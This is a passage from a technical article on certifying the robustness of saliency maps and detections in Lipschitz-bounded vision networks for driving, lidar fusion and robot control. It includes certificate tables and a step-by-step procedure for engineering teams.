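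Overall pixel accuracy can be high even when results for small objects are poor. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues certify the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The IoU was 47.4% without perturbation, and its guaranteed minimum fell to 31.8% at an ℓ2 size of 0.01 and to 3.8% at 0.1. A perturbation of size 0.1 can change a single colour value by about 25 grey levels, or every value in the image by about a seventieth of a grey level. The true minimum may be higher, because the proof allows for changes in the scores that may be impossible to produce by changing the image.

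The Lipschitz bound also reduced ordinary accuracy. In a direct comparison on Cityscapes, pixel accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.1%, and mean IoU fell from 64.6% to 51.8%. The lower figures are for the most accurate Lipschitz-bounded version, whose predictions were too easy to change for its certificates to be useful. The versions in the table were trained for larger margins.

### Which output to explain

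A segmentation network with 19 classes produces about 20 million scores for a 1024 by 1024 image, and each score has its own gradient map. To explain why the network detects a pedestrian, an engineer could use the average margin of "person" over "road" across the pixels the network labelled as the pedestrian. If the full list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the average margin over n pixels has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 L/√n. For a pedestrian of 400 pixels and L = 1, this bound is about 0.07.

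The curvature constant shrinks by the same factor of √n, so a perturbation changes the raw gradient map less. But averaging can also shorten the gradient, so the limit on how far the map can rotate does not necessarily improve. The set of pixels must stay fixed at the original prediction, because if it were chosen again after each perturbation, the average could jump whenever a pixel joined or left the set.

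Object detectors have a similar problem. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes, each with class scores and coordinates, then keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes its near-duplicates. A tiny perturbation can change which box is kept, so that the map explains a different box. An engineer can avoid this by differentiating the output of one fixed proposal before the deletion step, but must certify separately that a suitable box is kept. That output can be a class score, whose gradient shows why the network detects a car, or a coordinate, whose gradient shows why it places an edge of the box where it does.

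Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. Perturbations of these points are measured in metres, so a combined Lipschitz bound for a camera and a lidar requires choosing how many metres count as much as one unit of brightness. Many lidar networks also sort the points into grid cells. This step can make the output jump when a point crosses a cell boundary, even if every later layer is 1-Lipschitz.

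A robot controller often has no classes, so it has no margin. Its certificate can instead limit the change in a command, such as the steering angle, and its saliency map can show the gradient of that command. Suppose the angle changes by at most 1 degree per unit of ℓ2 distance. Raising every value of a 1920 by 1080 frame by one grey level could then change the steering angle by up to 9.8 degrees. The command also affects what the camera records next, so limiting the error in each frame does not by itself limit how far the robot strays from its path.

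*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives human–robot collaboration as a reason to study Lipschitz constants and proposes a formula for estimating them from a network's architecture. An engineer could use such an estimate to compare designs but not to certify one.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a certificate for gradient maps of a Lipschitz-bounded network on driving or robot data. When Brau and colleagues discuss other domains for Lipschitz-based robustness, they cover segmentation and text but not saliency maps. CORGI certifies maps on traffic signs without a built-in Lipschitz bound, while Massena and colleagues use such a bound on street scenes but certify only classes.

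### Rain, blur, stickers and turning cars

An ℓ2 radius covers every pattern of change up to a given size, but most changes on the road are much larger. The next table gives the sizes of changes to the 32 by 32 sign. The white bar of the sign is 16 pixels long, and two of its three colour values differ from those of the red background by 0.8.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size | Within label radius (0.424)? | Within explanation radius (0.025)? |
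|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to whole grey levels (typical) | 0.063 | Yes | No |
| Every value raised by one grey level | 0.217 | Yes | No |
| One black pixel stuck at white | 1.7 | No | No |
| Vertical blur over three pixels | 3.0 | No | No |
| A 4 by 4 sticker that changes values by 0.5 | 3.5 | No | No |
| White bar moved down by one pixel | 6.4 | No | No |

Moving the bar by one pixel changes the image far more than brightening the whole image by one grey level, but neither changes what the sign means. Rain and fog can also change most of the image. In the driving clips of Priyadershi and colleagues, disturbances changed the driving model's stated action in a share of cases that ranged from 10.1% for motion blur to 21.0% for increased brightness.

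A certificate can cover larger changes if it considers only those that a real process could cause. Some of these changes, such as a change in brightness or in the angle of a car ahead, can be described by one parameter. Huang, Chu and colleagues use this approach in *COMMIT* to certify detectors that combine a camera with lidar. They consider a car ahead that either rotates by up to 30 degrees in each direction or is between 10 and 15 metres away.

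For rotation, the program divides the range into steps of 0.1 degrees and simulates both sensors' data at each step. It adds noise to 1,000 copies of the data, runs the detector on each and records its confidence. The certified detector uses the median confidence. An angle between two steps gives slightly different data, so the program replaces the median at each step with a lower percentile and takes the lowest result over all steps. If m and p are the largest distances to the nearest step for the image and the point cloud, and σ and s are the corresponding noise levels, the percentile is

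Φ(−√(m²/σ² + p²/s²)),

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. If each distance is half of its noise level, this gives the 24th percentile.

The overall guarantee holds with 95% confidence and relies on the assumption that the data change no more within each small step than between its ends. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption empirically but did not prove it.

The experiments used 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The next table gives the share of scenes in which the program certified a confidence of at least 0.8 and the share in which it certified an IoU of at least 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes.

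| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, rotation | Box, rotation | Confidence, distance | Box, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

Using both sensors helped some detectors, but the method of combining the data mattered as much. FocalsConv provably detected the rotating car in every scene, yet the program could not certify the position of its box in any of them. A result of 0% can come from a weak proof as well as from a poor detector. For example, MVX-Net placed its box correctly under every tested rotation but received no certificate for the box's position. The 99.7% reported for MVX-Net is probably a mistake, because it is higher than the 93.5% measured under attack and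 no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage.

These certificates cover detections, not saliency maps. Taking small steps could also work for a Lipschitz-bounded network, without added noise. The engineer would compute a radius at each step and check that every image in between lies within the radius of a neighbouring step. With radii like those in the sign example, a certificate for the map would need steps about 17 times smaller than a certificate for the label would. The interval Jacobians that Laurel, Yang and colleagues computed for rotation, haze and contrast are another possible starting point.

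When a car turns or comes closer, a faithful saliency map should move with it, so comparing the old and new maps pixel by pixel would penalise correct behaviour. The certificate should instead require most of the saliency to stay on the car, whose outline is known in a simulation. A sticker needs a different approach because it can change a few pixels by any amount. For a fixed sticker position, interval propagation can let the covered pixel values range from 0 to 1 and hold the rest fixed, but the engineer has to repeat this for every position.

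### Steps for a team

A team that wants to use certified maps could proceed as follows.

1. Write the claim before computing anything. Record who will use the map, which output it explains, the type of map, the norm, the tolerance and the region it must stay on.
2. Measure the changes that the certificate should cover. Photograph a still scene repeatedly and compute the distances between the images. With sensor noise of two grey levels per value, two images of the 32 by 32 sign would typically be 0.61 apart, already outside the label radius. Record the distribution of distances for each camera and lighting condition.
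3. Choose the network, the map and the certification method to suit those distances. Record the accuracy lost compared with an unconstrained network, separately for rare classes such as pedestrians.
4. Freeze the whole pipeline, including cropping, resizing and number format. Record the exact weights and a proven upper bound on every constant, along with the program that computed it.
5. Compute both radii for each test image. Record the full distribution, including images with no certificate, and the share of measured changes from step 2 that fall within the smaller radius.
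6. Attack the map just inside and well outside its certified radius. Record the smallest successful attack on the deployed network.
7. Test whether the map is faithful, using randomised weights, deletion of regions and planted shortcuts. Record the results for the exact map that the developers or investigators will see.
8. Decide what the vehicle should do when the label radius is too small, and how often this may happen. During operation, record the network's input without loss, the scores, the label radius and the software version.
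9. Repeat steps 4 to 7 after any retraining, compression of the weights or change of camera. Record which earlier certificates are no longer valid.
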